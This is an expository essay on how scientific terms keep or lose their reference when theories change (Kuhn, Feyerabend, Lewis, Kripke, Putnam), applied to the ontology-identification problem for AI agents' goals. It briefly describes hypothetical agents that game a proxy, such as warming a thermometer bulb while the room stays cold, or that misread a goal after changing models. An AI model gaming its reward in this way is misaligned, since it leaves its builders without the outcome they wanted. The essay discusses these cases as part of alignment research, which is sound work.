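# Reference of Scientific Terms Across Theory Change as a Model for Goal Terms

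## The question: what a goal word picks out after its theory is replaced

Reference is the relation between a word and what it picks out. Since the 1960s, philosophers of science have argued about what happens to that relation when scientists replace one theory with another. They disagree, for example, about whether "mass" picks out the same quantity in Newton's mechanics and in Einstein's, and whether "phlogiston" ever picked out anything. A smaller literature, which began in 2011, deals with the same problem for artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions to achieve a goal. Such an agent works from a world model, its internal account of what exists and how things behave. If its programmers state the goal in that model's terms and the agent later adopts a different model, it is unclear what the goal then requires.

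*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the programmers can write the goal as a condition on atoms. If the agent then replaces its classical model with a quantum one, atoms are no longer basic or clearly defined, and the new model may contain no symbol for them.

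Quantum theory has a perfectly good notion of temperature, but it separates two definitions that agree in classical physics. The first defines temperature as the average kinetic energy (energy of motion) of the atoms, up to a constant factor. The second defines it as the quantity that two bodies have in common once heat has stopped flowing between them. For an atom vibrating along a line, classical theory puts the average kinetic energy at kT/2, where T is the heat-flow temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so it makes no difference which definition the programmers had in mind. Quantum theory puts it at (hf/4)·coth(hf/2kT), where f is the frequency of the vibration and h is Planck's constant. This is close to kT/2 at high temperatures, but near absolute zero it levels off at hf/4 instead of vanishing. The two readings of the goal are therefore practically the same instruction for the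 air in a warm room, but not for a crystal at one degree above absolute zero. In the crystal's case, an agent that goes by heat flow can carry out the instruction, while an agent that goes by kinetic energy will look for a state in which the atoms have less kinetic energy than quantum theory allows.

### Reference, extension and ontology

Work on reference has mostly focused on names, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), concepts, mental maps and pictures can refer too. A symbol inside a program can therefore also refer. A goal term is a symbol in an agent's goal that is meant to pick out something in the world, as "diamond" does in "make diamonds".

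What a word refers to is different from what its users believe about the referent. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of the name "David Cameron". One speaker thinks of Cameron as the prime minister who called the Brexit referendum, Samantha Cameron thinks of him as her husband, and both are talking about the same man. If the couple divorced, she would describe him differently but still be referring to the same man. Philosophers disagree about how far such beliefs determine reference. Descriptivists hold that a name refers to whatever uniquely fits the description the speaker has in mind. The causal-historical theory holds that a name refers to the thing somebody first gave it to, and that later speakers inherit the referent from earlier ones, whatever they believe about it.

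The extension of a general word is the set of things to which it applies, so the extension of "electron" is all electrons. For a quantity such as temperature, the extension is the assignment of a number to each body that has a temperature. Finding out the extension of a scientific word usually takes some theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) points out that virtually every method of measuring temperature rests on laws of thermodynamics. A gas thermometer, for example, relies on the law that a gas changes in volume in proportion to its change in temperature. Replacing the theory can therefore disturb both the beliefs about temperature and the means of measuring it.

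An ontology is the list of kinds of things and properties that a theory says exist. The philosopher Mary Hesse, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, described it as an attempt to answer "What is the world really made of?" and thought that no part of science was more subject to radical change. In computer science, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) explains, an ontology is the way a particular system represents reality. Both definitions apply to an artificial agent, because its representation of reality is the only theory it has. An ontology shift is the replacement of an agent's world model by one with different basic things and properties.

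### Why the old goal has no value on new states

Programmers can express a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a standard model of an agent with such a function. The world is in some state z, in a set Z of possible states, and the agent cannot see z directly. It receives noisy observations and keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over Z. It also has a transition rule T(z′ | z, a), which gives the probability that the world will move to state z′ if the agent takes action a in state z. The model may not match the world, as when a delivery drone has a mislabeled map.

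Most learning does not change the set Z. If an agent believes a room is at 18 degrees, then reads a thermometer and believes it is at 21, it has moved probability from some members of Z to others, and its utility function still assigns a number to each of them. In an ontology shift, the set itself changes. De Blanc calls the old model O₀ and the new one O₁, and writes the utility function as U: O₀ → ℝ, which maps states of the old model to real numbers. A function has values only on its domain, so if s is a state of O₁ but not of O₀, U(s) is undefined, rather than zero or very low. A programmer could make every new state count as zero, but once the agent fully accepted the new model, it would have no reason to prefer any action to another.

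The gap opens before the agent has made up its mind. An agent that gives some probability to each of two models has to compute, for every action a,

P(O₀)·E[U | O₀, a] + P(O₁)·E[U | O₁, a],

where E stands for the expected value. The right-hand term has no value until something extends U to the states of O₁, however small P(O₁) may be. De Blanc's own proposal is to build a map from the new states back to the old ones and to read the utilities off through the map. Any such map carries with it a view about what the goal terms pick out, since it determines which quantum states count as having the right temperature.

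One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal only in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, or percepts, which stay the same sort of thing whichever model the agent holds. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, has a goal of this kind because it maximizes a reward that it receives as an input. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in its environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. For example, an agent whose goal is a certain thermometer reading can warm the bulb and leave the room cold.

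Choosing a very precise goal does not help either. The web page *ontology identification* considers an agent that should turn as much matter as possible into diamond, with success measured by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four others. Although this goal is more precisely defined than most, the agent's representation of carbon atoms may still change. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a related worry, arguing that AI systems alter the society they work in so much that words such as "helpfulness" and "fairness" come to express different concepts. It also argues that retraining on fresh human preferences does not fix this, because people state those preferences in the old vocabulary. The temperature case is better suited to asking about reference, because only the agent's account of the world changes and not the world itself.

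### Four words from the history of science

The historical debate centers on a few examples. Physicists kept the word "mass" when relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, but relativity has two quantities in place of Newton's one, and only one of them increases with speed. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance they called phlogiston, and their successors dropped the word along with the theory. Physicists also dropped "caloric", the name of a supposed fluid of heat, although the caloric theory had worked well. The word "electron" has survived several theories of what electrons are like, including Rutherford's and Bohr's models of the atom and later quantum mechanics.

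These examples suggest three situations an agent might face after its model changes. It may have only learned more about the same thing, as physicists seem to have done with the electron. The goal term then keeps its referent, and only the beliefs around it need revision. Or the term may have several candidate successors, as "mass" has. Michael Devitt's *Reference* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports Hartry Field's view that "mass" as a Newtonian used it did not determinately refer to either relativistic quantity and partially referred to both. That view is acceptable as an account of Newtonian physics, but it is less useful to an agent told to keep the mass of a particle beam below some limit, since the beam may satisfy the limit on one quantity and break it on the other. Lastly, the term may have no successor and pick out nothing, as appears to be the case with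 phlogiston, which is called reference failure.

Reference can fail without an ontology shift. Pärnpuu imagines a system with the goal of finding a certain person's sister when that person has no sister. The system's ontology includes sisters, so it can still represent what finding her would have involved. An agent ordered to remove the phlogiston from a room is worse off once it has modern chemistry, because its new model includes no such kind of substance.

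How the agent should classify its situation, and therefore how it should respond, depends on the theory of reference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on theoretical terms, a strict descriptivist has to conclude that a word failed to refer if any part of the accepted description of its referent was wrong. Earlier physicists were wrong about some properties of electrons, so even "electron" would count as a reference failure. The causal theory has the opposite problem. According to the standard complaints, which Hao summarizes in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, descriptivists cannot explain how terms keep referring when theories change, and causal theorists make reference so easy that they cannot explain how it ever fails.

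In the case of temperature, the same physics allows different answers, depending on how the goal term's reference was fixed. If the term refers to whatever makes thermometers rise and fall, the agent has only learned more about it. If the term was tied equally to kinetic energy and heat flow, it has two candidate successors. If it can refer only to a property of classical atoms, with definite positions and speeds, it refers to nothing, because no such atoms exist.

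### Why it matters, and what to ask of each account

Philosophers took up the problem to decide whether science makes progress in describing one world. If chemists before and after Lavoisier, or physicists before and after Einstein, were talking about different things, then the later scientists changed the subject rather than correcting the earlier ones or learning more about what they had studied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on theory change, Hilary Putnam counted continuity of reference among the theses of scientific realism, the view that theories are at least roughly true of a world that includes unobservable things. Without continuity, Putnam foresaw a "disastrous" induction in which, if no term in the science of fifty years ago referred, then presumably no term in present science refers. More recently, Beebe and Dellsén, in *The Centrality of Progressive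 Realism to the Scientific Realism Debate*, surveyed scientists from seven disciplines and historians and philosophers of science. They found that views about scientific progress predicted a person's attitude to realism better than views about whether the phenomena exist independently of minds.

With so much at stake, philosophers were tempted to pick the theory of reference that gave the result they wanted. The same encyclopedia entry objects that critics of realism beg the question if they adopt a theory on which reference is bound to vary radically with every change of theory. It also records the converse complaint that, on the causal theory, a term refers whenever the phenomena that led to its introduction have some cause or other. This is a reason for caution in borrowing the philosophers' results, since an account that works well for defending the progress of science may not keep a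 machine doing what its builders wanted.

The question also has more immediate practical consequences for goals. Historians can disagree for decades about which of two quantities Newtonian "mass" referred to without changing the result of any experiment. But an agent has to act, and different answers lead to different actions, as with the crystal near absolute zero. Even doing nothing affects the region's temperature.

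Every account of reference should answer three questions. If the account is right, does the old term pick out one thing, several things or nothing? Which facts determine this? Could an agent apply the account when it changes models, or only in hindsight?

To work out what an old term refers to, a descriptivist needs to know which descriptions went with it and, to avoid the strict verdict on "electron", which of them mattered most. A causal theorist needs to know what the term was first attached to. For a goal term, that means facts about the programmers or the agent's training that the agent may have no record of. Predictive success is no substitute for these facts. *Natural Latents* (2025), which asks when the concepts of one model are certain to have counterparts in another, starts from the point, popularized by W. V. Quine, that two models can agree in every testable prediction and still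 differ completely in their internal structure. An agent could therefore know that its new model predicts everything the old one did without knowing which part of the new model, if any, corresponds to "temperature".

Philosophers who now ask what "electron" referred to in 1900 can draw on all the physics since then. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has objected that this hindsight makes the history look more continuous than it was, because realists use present theory both to pick out the parts of an old theory that explain its success and to judge which parts were true. The agent in de Blanc's example has only the old model, the new one and its observations so far. It doesn't have the model that may one day replace the new one, and it needs an answer before it next decides whether to turn on the heating.

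## Terms defined by their theory: Kuhn, Feyerabend and Lewis, 1962 to 1970

In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend each argued that successive scientific theories can be incommensurable, meaning that the terms of one may have no exact translation into the terms of the next. If they were right, an agent that replaces its world model cannot simply carry its goal over to the new model, even if that model has a symbol with the same name. Both relied on the idea that a theoretical term gets its meaning from the theory around it. David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) started from much the same idea but turned it into a method for working out what such a term refers to. With some allowance for error, the method lets many terms keep their referents when the theory changes.

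### From a change of theory to a change of reference

Kuhn and Feyerabend were arguing against the logical positivists. On the positivists' account, observational words such as "red" get their meaning from experience, and theoretical words such as "electron" get theirs through links to the observational ones. Scientists can then state the predictions of two rival theories in the same observational vocabulary and check which theory does better. Sankey (2000), in *The language of science*, explains that the argument for incommensurability begins by denying that any such neutral vocabulary exists. With descriptivism added, the argument runs as follows:

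1. A term gets its meaning from its place in a theory, that is, from the laws and descriptions in which it occurs.
2. When scientists replace the theory, those laws and descriptions change.
3. The term therefore changes its meaning, even if scientists keep the word.
4. A term refers to whatever fits the description that gives its meaning.
5. If nothing fits both the old description and the new one, the term has either changed its referent or lost it.

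The idea that theories give words their meaning is older than 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, versions of it appear in the work of Pierre Duhem and Henri Poincaré, but Feyerabend's is perhaps the most explicit.

Kuhn's best-known example, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, is mass. Physicists commonly derive Newton's laws from Einstein's by considering only speeds far below that of light. Kuhn called this derivation spurious because the resulting equations look like Newton's but their symbols still stand for Einsteinian space, time and mass (quoted in Norton 2010, *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*). Newtonian mass is conserved, whereas Einsteinian mass can turn into energy. Physicists can measure both in the same way at low speeds, but Kuhn insisted that even then they are not the same. He made a similar claim about the word "earth". He said that a fixed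 position was part of what Copernicus's opponents meant by it, so Copernicus had to change its meaning before a moving earth made sense.

Feyerabend wanted a general account of scientific progress. *Feyerabend and incommensurability* (Ryan, 2002) reports that he attributed three conditions to the positivists: that the old theory follows logically from the new one, that the two are consistent, and that their terms keep the same meanings. Feyerabend argued that major changes of theory violate all three. For example, in classical thermodynamics heat never flows by itself from a cold body to a hot one, but in the molecular theory such flows are only very improbable. He concluded that no concept in the molecular theory obeys the strict old law, so the old concept of temperature has no equivalent there. He also thought that classical mass could not be defined exactly within relativity, because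 the definition would imply that light travels infinitely fast.

Norton also records that in 1965 Feyerabend added a test for change of meaning. Under this test, a new theory changes meanings if it implies that none of the old concepts applies to anything, or if it replaces the system of classes into which the old theory sorted things. If scientists only revise their beliefs about the members of existing classes, meanings stay the same.

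An agent's classes could change without anyone noticing. If the symbols stay the same, the agent acquires a new goal even though nobody has edited the written goal.

### Whether reference has to change with meaning

The philosopher Israel Scheffler gave an early reply in *Science and Subjectivity* (1967). He used Gottlob Frege's distinction between a term's sense, the concept a speaker grasps in understanding it, and its reference. "Morning Star" and "Evening Star" differ in sense but both refer to Venus. Sankey illustrates Scheffler's point with two speakers, one who claims that the Evening Star is a star and one who claims that the Morning Star is a planet. They cannot both be right, so they disagree about the same object even though their terms differ in sense. Likewise, a term can differ in meaning between two theories without differing in reference.

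Kuhn and Feyerabend could answer that reference does change in the cases that interested them. If the sense of a term determines its reference, and the new theory's description is different enough, then the new description will pick out something else. Sankey's plausible example is "atom", which modern physicists do not seem to use for the kind of thing that ancient philosophers had in mind. Scheffler's logical point still holds, but it shows only that reference can stay the same. Whether it does in a particular case depends on whether the old and new descriptions fit the same thing.

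The claim that all terms change their reference at once is much harder to defend. Sankey reports the objection that theories with no meanings in common could hardly be rival explanations of the same phenomena. Ryan finds a similar tension in Feyerabend, who needed the old and new theories to contradict each other but also held that their claims were largely logically independent. Two statements about entirely different things cannot contradict each other. Similarly, an agent can have a reason to prefer its new model only if both models make predictions about some of the same things, such as its sensor readings.

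Norton explains the disagreement by what else a term could refer to. If a bag holds coins of about five grams each and the coins weigh 51 grams, there are ten of them, because there can't be 10.2. Norton calls a set of possible referents sparse if it has gaps like this, and dense if every candidate has others arbitrarily close to it. The fractions 22/7 and 355/113 are both close to pi but are different numbers, so a small error in describing a number is enough to pick out the wrong one. If the candidates are sparse, a term can keep its referent despite a good deal of error, even on a descriptivist theory.

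Norton considers the candidates for "mass" and "temperature" sparse and concludes that both famous examples fail. Newton's theory and Einstein's assign practically the same mass to the Moon, and he sees nothing else nearby for the word to refer to. His argument seems more convincing for temperature than for mass, because "mass" could refer to either rest mass or relativistic mass, which differ by only about six parts in a trillion at the Moon's speed around the Earth. Norton does not expect to end the dispute. He thinks realists will tend to see sparse candidates and antirealists dense ones, because antirealists regard the referents as partly constructed by the theory. The problem is somewhat easier for an agent's builders, since many of their goals concern planets, buildings or people, which are sparse on almost anybody's view.

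### Lewis's method

Lewis agreed that a new theoretical term gets its meaning from the theory that introduces it. However, he divided vocabulary by whether a word was new rather than whether it was observational. T-terms are the words a theory T introduces. O-terms are all the words people already understood, whether they come from everyday experience, mathematics or an earlier theory.

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis (1972) describes a detective explaining a murder to the guests at a country house. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body, that X was once the victim's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The guests have never heard these three names, but they understand everything else, so by the end they know what somebody must have done to be X. If they find out that the story is true of Plum,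 Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum.

In the general version, Lewis writes the whole theory as one long sentence, the postulate T[t₁, …, tₙ], in which t₁ to tₙ are the new terms. Replacing these terms with variables gives the formula T[x₁, …, xₙ], which contains only O-terms. Any n things that make the formula true, taken in order, are a realization of the theory. The Ramsey sentence, which takes its name from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, asserts that there is at least one realization:

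∃x₁ … ∃xₙ T[x₁, …, xₙ].

The Ramsey sentence has the same consequences in the old vocabulary as the postulate, so it makes the same predictions. But the new terms do not occur in it, and it cannot fix what they refer to. For this purpose Lewis adds a definition. If there is a single new term t, the definition is

t = ιx T[x],

where ιx means "the one and only x such that". If there are several new terms, the first names the first member of the only realization, the second names the second member, and so on. A term therefore refers to whatever fills the role that the theory describes, provided that exactly one thing fills it.

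In his 1970 paper, Lewis treats a term as naming nothing if nothing fills its role. His example is "phlogiston". Rudolf Carnap, a leading positivist, had proposed a weaker rule, by which a theory's new terms name a realization of the theory if it has one, but which leaves open what they name if it has none. Lewis thought this too modest, because it suggests that phlogiston may be something chemists have no hope of identifying. He also rejected Hilary Putnam's objection that an account like his would make the terms of a false theory meaningless, since people know what "Santa Claus" would name if the story were true.

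Lewis changed his mind about what a term names when several things fill its role. In 1970 he concluded that it names nothing, because any choice among the candidates would be arbitrary and scientists can reasonably hope for theories with a single realization. He treated this partly as a claim about how people use language, and proposed asking what an audience would say on learning that a theory had two realizations. Calling the theory false would support his account, and calling it true would support Carnap's. He kept this view in the 1972 paper. *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) allows a term to refer equally to two candidates and cites Hartry Field's treatment of "mass" as an illustration. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis says that he used to think such a name had no referent and now leans toward calling it ambiguous. The later view is more useful to an agent, which can at least look for an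 action that satisfies the goal on both readings.

A theory may also be slightly wrong. If the detective says Y was in the attic at 11:17 but the correct time was 11:37, the story is not strictly true of anyone. In 1970 Lewis mostly set this complication aside, suggesting that a slightly weaker theory T′ could define the terms, so that whatever nearly realizes T fully realizes T′. Under the explicit rule in his 1972 paper, the terms name the members of the nearest realization if there is a single nearest one and it is near enough. If two are equally near, the terms name nothing, although on his 1984 view they would refer to both.

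The method could help an agent that changes models. Lewis argued that identifications between things in an old theory and things in a new one can follow by logic, whereas philosophers had usually thought that scientists choose them for the sake of simplicity. Suppose that biologists define a hormone by the cells that secrete it and the reactions it regulates, and that biochemists later find that only one substance fits the definition. It follows that the hormone is that substance. Similarly, an agent could search its new model for the things that fill the role of its goal term. If the new model implied that exactly one thing did, the agent could calculate how to rebind the term, that is, which thing in the new model to attach it to.

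The new model has to be quite complete for this to work. In Lewis's example, biochemists must know that a certain gland secretes nothing else. The old vocabulary must also keep its reference, since Lewis defines new words using old ones. In *Putnam's Paradox* he agrees with Putnam that if people tried to define all their words at once in this way, almost any world would make almost any theory true, in countless ways. An agent whose entire model changes would be in this position unless some of its symbols, perhaps those for its sensors, kept referring to the same things. Lewis's remedy was to restrict reference to things and classes with reasonably natural boundaries. This would favor silver things, for example, over a miscellaneous object made of some coffee, a sparrow and a shoe.

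### Neptune and Vulcan

Two planets that astronomers posited in the nineteenth century show how the method works. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's laws. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier attributed this to the pull of an unknown planet and calculated its position. On September 23, 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune from the Berlin Observatory, within one degree of that position.

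For Lewis's purposes, the postulate can be short: N is a planet beyond Uranus whose pull makes Uranus depart from its predicted path. Astronomers understood every word except "N" before the search began. Only Neptune fills this role, so N is Neptune, even though the name "Neptune" came only after the discovery.

But Le Verrier's theory also put the planet's average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's, with a lower limit of about 35, and its mass at about 36 times the Earth's. Neptune's actual distance is about 30 times the Earth's and its mass about 17 times. If the postulate includes Le Verrier's figures, nothing realizes it and N does not exist. The American astronomer Benjamin Peirce drew nearly this conclusion in 1847, when he argued that Neptune was not the planet of the calculations and that Galle had found it by a happy accident. On Lewis's rule for slightly mistaken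 theories, N is still Neptune, because no other planet comes close to fitting.

Le Verrier tried the same kind of explanation for Mercury. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and in 1859 he reported that it was moving faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. The excess was 38 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), which later measurements raised to 43. He suggested that one or more bodies were circling the Sun inside Mercury's orbit. The supposed planet was soon named Vulcan, and several observers reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

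The postulate for Vulcan is that V is a planet inside Mercury's orbit whose pull causes Mercury's unexplained movement. No object fits this description, so "Vulcan" has no referent. Le Verrier proposed both Neptune and Vulcan on similar grounds, and their descriptions have the same form. Neither he nor an agent in his position could have told from the descriptions alone which one would turn out to be empty.

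### An agent with orders to land on Vulcan

Suppose that an agent's world model consists of Newtonian mechanics and the planetary data of 1860, and that its programmers tell it to land a probe on the planet that disturbs Mercury's orbit, by which they mean Vulcan. The agent then adopts general relativity, which explains the orbit without such a planet, but it still has the instruction to land the probe there.

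If the agent considers only the words of the order, several planets are possible targets. Venus moves Mercury's closest point to the Sun by about 278 arcseconds per century, Jupiter by about 154 and the Earth by about 90. Astronomers in 1860 knew that all of these planets disturb Mercury's orbit. The programmers meant the planet responsible for the motion that these known effects left unexplained, so the agent has to consult the theory behind the order.

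If it applies that theory strictly, the agent finds that its target does not exist. This is correct as astronomy, but it does not help the agent choose what to do. If instead it looks for the nearest realization, it needs some way of measuring nearness. The simplest is to divide the theory into clauses and count how many of them each candidate satisfies:

| Clause | Venus | Jupiter | The Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
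| It is a planet | yes | yes | no |
| It lies inside Mercury's orbit | no | no | yes |
| Its gravity acts on Mercury | yes | yes | yes |
| It causes the movement that the known planets do not explain | no | no | yes |

The Sun satisfies the most clauses, three out of four, because in general relativity its gravity alone produces the extra 43 arcseconds. An agent that counted clauses this way would send its probe into the Sun. If being a planet counts three times as much as anything else, Venus and Jupiter tie at four out of six, ahead of the Sun's three, and by Lewis's 1972 rule the term again names nothing. The result also depends on how the clauses are worded. If the second one requires the object to circle the Sun inside Mercury's orbit, the Sun no longer satisfies it, and with equal weights all three candidates are tied.

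Most people would probably want the agent to report that there is no such planet and ask for new orders. Lewis's method can give this result if certain clauses are essential, meaning that anything that fails to satisfy them is not even a near-realization. Lewis considers this possibility in the 1972 paper for some common beliefs about the mind, but doesn't endorse it. In Vulcan's case, the agent would have to treat both being a planet and causing the unexplained movement as essential. Whether it should do so depends on what the programmers wanted, which is not stated in the postulate. If they hoped to study a new world, the Sun is no substitute, but if they wanted to know what was affecting Mercury, an instrument near the Sun might serve them well.

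### How near is near enough

As with "electron", a strict reading would leave most goal terms referring to nothing the first time the theory that defines them is corrected. Lewis remarked that scientific theories are "often nearly realized but rarely realized". If a theory has 100 clauses, each with an independent 99 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 37 percent. On Kuhn's account of the word "earth", an agent told to bring a rock sample back to the earth would no longer have a destination once it learned that the planet moves.

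In 1972 Lewis suggested requiring only that most of the clauses hold, so that a few mistakes do not matter. If the theory in the example can have up to five false clauses, its chance of passing rises to more than 99.9 percent. But more candidates can also meet this weaker requirement. Lewis had noted in 1970 that a stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none. Builders who want a goal to survive mistakes therefore have to accept a greater chance that the agent will find more than one thing to pursue.

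In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis calls the boundary between an imperfect referent and no referent vague. His example is "dephlogisticated air", a phrase from the phlogiston theory. He supposes that no fact settles whether it refers to oxygen or to nothing. An agent ordered to fill a tank with dephlogisticated air would have to choose between using oxygen and reporting that the order is impossible.

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that nothing seems to determine which of a theory's assumptions belong to a term's definition. He argues that this imprecision usually does no harm, because it doesn't change what the term refers to. Scientists need to refine the definition, he argues, only in the special cases where the imprecision makes reference indeterminate.

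An agent could use this as a test, trying many weightings of the clauses and acting only if the same candidate won under nearly all of them. Neptune passes easily, as does the earth in Kuhn's example, but the ranking of the candidates for Vulcan changes with every adjustment. Programmers would not need to find the one correct weighting in advance, though someone would still have to judge which weightings are reasonable and when the agent should stop and ask. The agent could still go wrong if its new model left out the right candidate.

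In 1970, Lewis also considered whether the original or the current version of a theory should define its terms once scientists have revised it. If the current version defines them, their meanings change slightly with every revision, and two physicists who disagree about the value of a constant mean different things by the same word. An agent's goal could then change along with its model. If the original version defines them, their meanings stay fixed, but a term will usually refer only by way of a near-realization, since later scientists will believe that the original was false in some respect. Lewis thought that either answer was defensible but had drawbacks, and he hoped for something in between, without knowing what it would look like.

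Under the second answer, a historian of physics would know more than a working physicist about the meaning of "electron", because the meaning would depend on how somebody introduced the word. Lewis found this surprising and compared it to the causal-historical view of names such as "Moses". For an agent, defining terms by the original theory would mean keeping a copy of the world model it had when its programmers wrote the goal, however many times it had since replaced that model.

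## Reference by causal history: Kripke, Putnam and the "electron", from 1970

On Lewis's account, builders who want a goal term to survive a change of theory have to decide how much error its definition can tolerate. Saul Kripke's causal-historical theory of names, which he argued for in lectures in 1970, seems to make this decision unnecessary. On his theory, a name can keep its referent even if most of its users' beliefs about the referent are false. Hilary Putnam independently reached a similar view and applied it to words such as "water", "gold" and "electron". Philosophers usually credit both men with what they call the causal theory of reference. Ian Hacking, a philosopher of science, argues that the two ended up with very different theories, and notes that Putnam preferred the word "historical" to "causal".

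### How a word gets its referent and keeps it

The theory has two parts, as Raatikainen (2007) explains in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*. First, somebody introduces a name by pointing at a thing or describing it, which Kripke called a baptism. Second, other people learn the name from those who were present and pass it on. Later speakers need not be able to identify the thing or remember who taught them the name. They only have to intend to use it for whatever the earlier speakers used it for. The word "causal" describes this chain of speakers. Kripke did not require causal contact with the thing itself, and he even allowed people to name numbers.

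A baptism by description relies on the description less than Lewis's method does, because it uses the description only to attach the name. Kripke suggested that astronomers may have introduced "Neptune" as a name for the planet that caused certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. Once the name was attached, they could forget the description or replace it. On this account, Le Verrier's mistaken figures for the planet's distance and mass don't affect what the name refers to, since they were beliefs about Neptune and not part of the description that picked it out.

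Words for kinds need a further step, because a baptism involves only a few samples and the word has to cover things that nobody present has seen. On Putnam's account, if s is a typical sample of water, then anything is water if and only if it is the same liquid as s. Scientists may take centuries to find out what makes two samples the same liquid, but the word covers the right things in the meantime. A piece of metal that only modern tests can distinguish from gold was therefore never gold, even in Archimedes' sense of the word. The samples must be reasonably uniform. According to Jacob McDowell's *Externalism without Essentialism*, Kripke thought that if half of the original "gold" had been one substance and half another, people might have concluded that there were two kinds of gold, or dropped the word.

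An artificial agent could get a goal term in two ways. If it learns the word "water" from its programmers, it inherits their referent, much as a child does. If its training attaches an internal symbol to samples, such as labeled photographs, the training is the baptism. Philosophers have recently begun to apply causal accounts of reference to machine learning systems.

### Twin Earth

Putnam's best-known argument for this view, published in 1975, concerns an imaginary planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth except that its lakes, rivers and taps contain a liquid with a long chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. At ordinary temperatures XYZ looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750 no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam supposes that an English speaker on Earth at that time has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth,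 with the same thoughts and feelings. He holds that the Earth speaker's "water" still referred to H₂O and the duplicate's to XYZ. If he is right, what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, not only on what is in the speaker's head.

The same argument applies to programs. Suppose engineers install identical copies of an agent on Earth and Twin Earth, each with the goal of filling a tank with water. On Putnam's view, the copies have different goals, and nobody could discover the difference by inspecting their code. If the engineers then ship the Earth copy to Twin Earth, its goal is still to fill the tank with H₂O, although the taps there supply XYZ and its sensors may not detect the difference.

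Putnam also argued that a speaker can rely on other people's knowledge. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because experts could tell them apart. An agent could defer to chemists in the same way, if there are chemists to ask and they agree.

### From Stoney's unit of charge to the quantum electron

The word "electron" is older than the discovery of the particle. In 1891 the Irish physicist George Johnstone Stoney gave this name to the smallest unit of electric charge, which he had inferred from electrolysis, the splitting of compounds by an electric current. Stoney's electrons could be positive or negative, and he thought they could not be removed from atoms.

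In 1897 J. J. Thomson studied cathode rays, which stream from the negative plate in a glass tube when most of the air has been pumped out and the voltage is high. He bent the rays with electric and magnetic fields and concluded that they consisted of negatively charged particles. Their charge per unit of mass was roughly a thousand times that of a hydrogen ion, whatever the gas in the tube or the metal of the plates. Thomson called the particles corpuscles. The physicist George FitzGerald suggested in the same year that they were free electrons, and other physicists eventually adopted the name "electron".

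Niels Bohr proposed in 1913 that electrons circle the nucleus of an atom in certain permitted orbits. In the quantum mechanics of the 1920s, electrons have no such orbits, because an electron never has an exact position and momentum at the same time. On a strict descriptivist reading, Bohr's word "electron" therefore referred to nothing.

Putnam (1975), in *What Is "Realism"?*, uses this case to introduce his Principle of Benefit of the Doubt. When speakers specify a referent by a description that fits nothing because some of their factual beliefs are wrong, Putnam says we should assume they would accept a reasonable correction, as long as it is clear what that correction would be. Quantum mechanics includes particles with the charge and mass that Bohr expected. There is one in each hydrogen atom, and electric current in a wire is a flow of them. So Bohr was referring to these particles.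 Bohr apparently thought so too, since he kept using the word "electron", without comment, while helping to develop quantum mechanics. Putnam treats Gregor Mendel's "gene" and John Dalton's "atom" in the same way, but not "phlogiston" or "ether", for which he thinks no reasonable correction exists.

The principle makes the causal theory more dependent on descriptions than it first appears. To decide that Bohr meant these particles, Putnam compares their charge, mass and effects with Bohr's account of them, which is close to looking for Lewis's nearest realization. The main difference is that Putnam asks what correction the speaker would accept. An agent may be able to ask its programmers this, though nobody can now ask Bohr.

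Putnam also thinks that the principle helps scientists find better theories. If they believe that the terms of a well-established theory refer, they can narrow their search to successors in which those terms still have referents. An agent should be wary of applying the same restriction to its goal terms. If its job were to remove phlogiston from a room, it would have a reason to reject modern chemistry, in which "phlogiston" has no referent.

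"Electron" is the best case for the causal theory because the samples stayed the same while the descriptions changed. A tube like Thomson's still produces particles with the same ratio of charge to mass. A historian can therefore say that Thomson, Bohr and present-day physicists all studied the same particles, without deciding which parts of Bohr's theory were essential. But even this case is clear only from 1897, when Thomson supplied the samples. Stoney had introduced the word in 1891, and if that was the baptism, "electron" first referred to an amount of charge, and physicists later applied it to a particle that carries that amount.

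### Samples belong to many kinds at once

Any sample belongs to several kinds. A tiger at the zoo, in Raatikainen's example, may also be a Siberian tiger, a feline and a mammal. If someone points at it and introduces a word for "that kind of thing", the pointing does not determine which of these kinds the word refers to. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the question is whether the speaker named the animal as a tiger or as a mammal.

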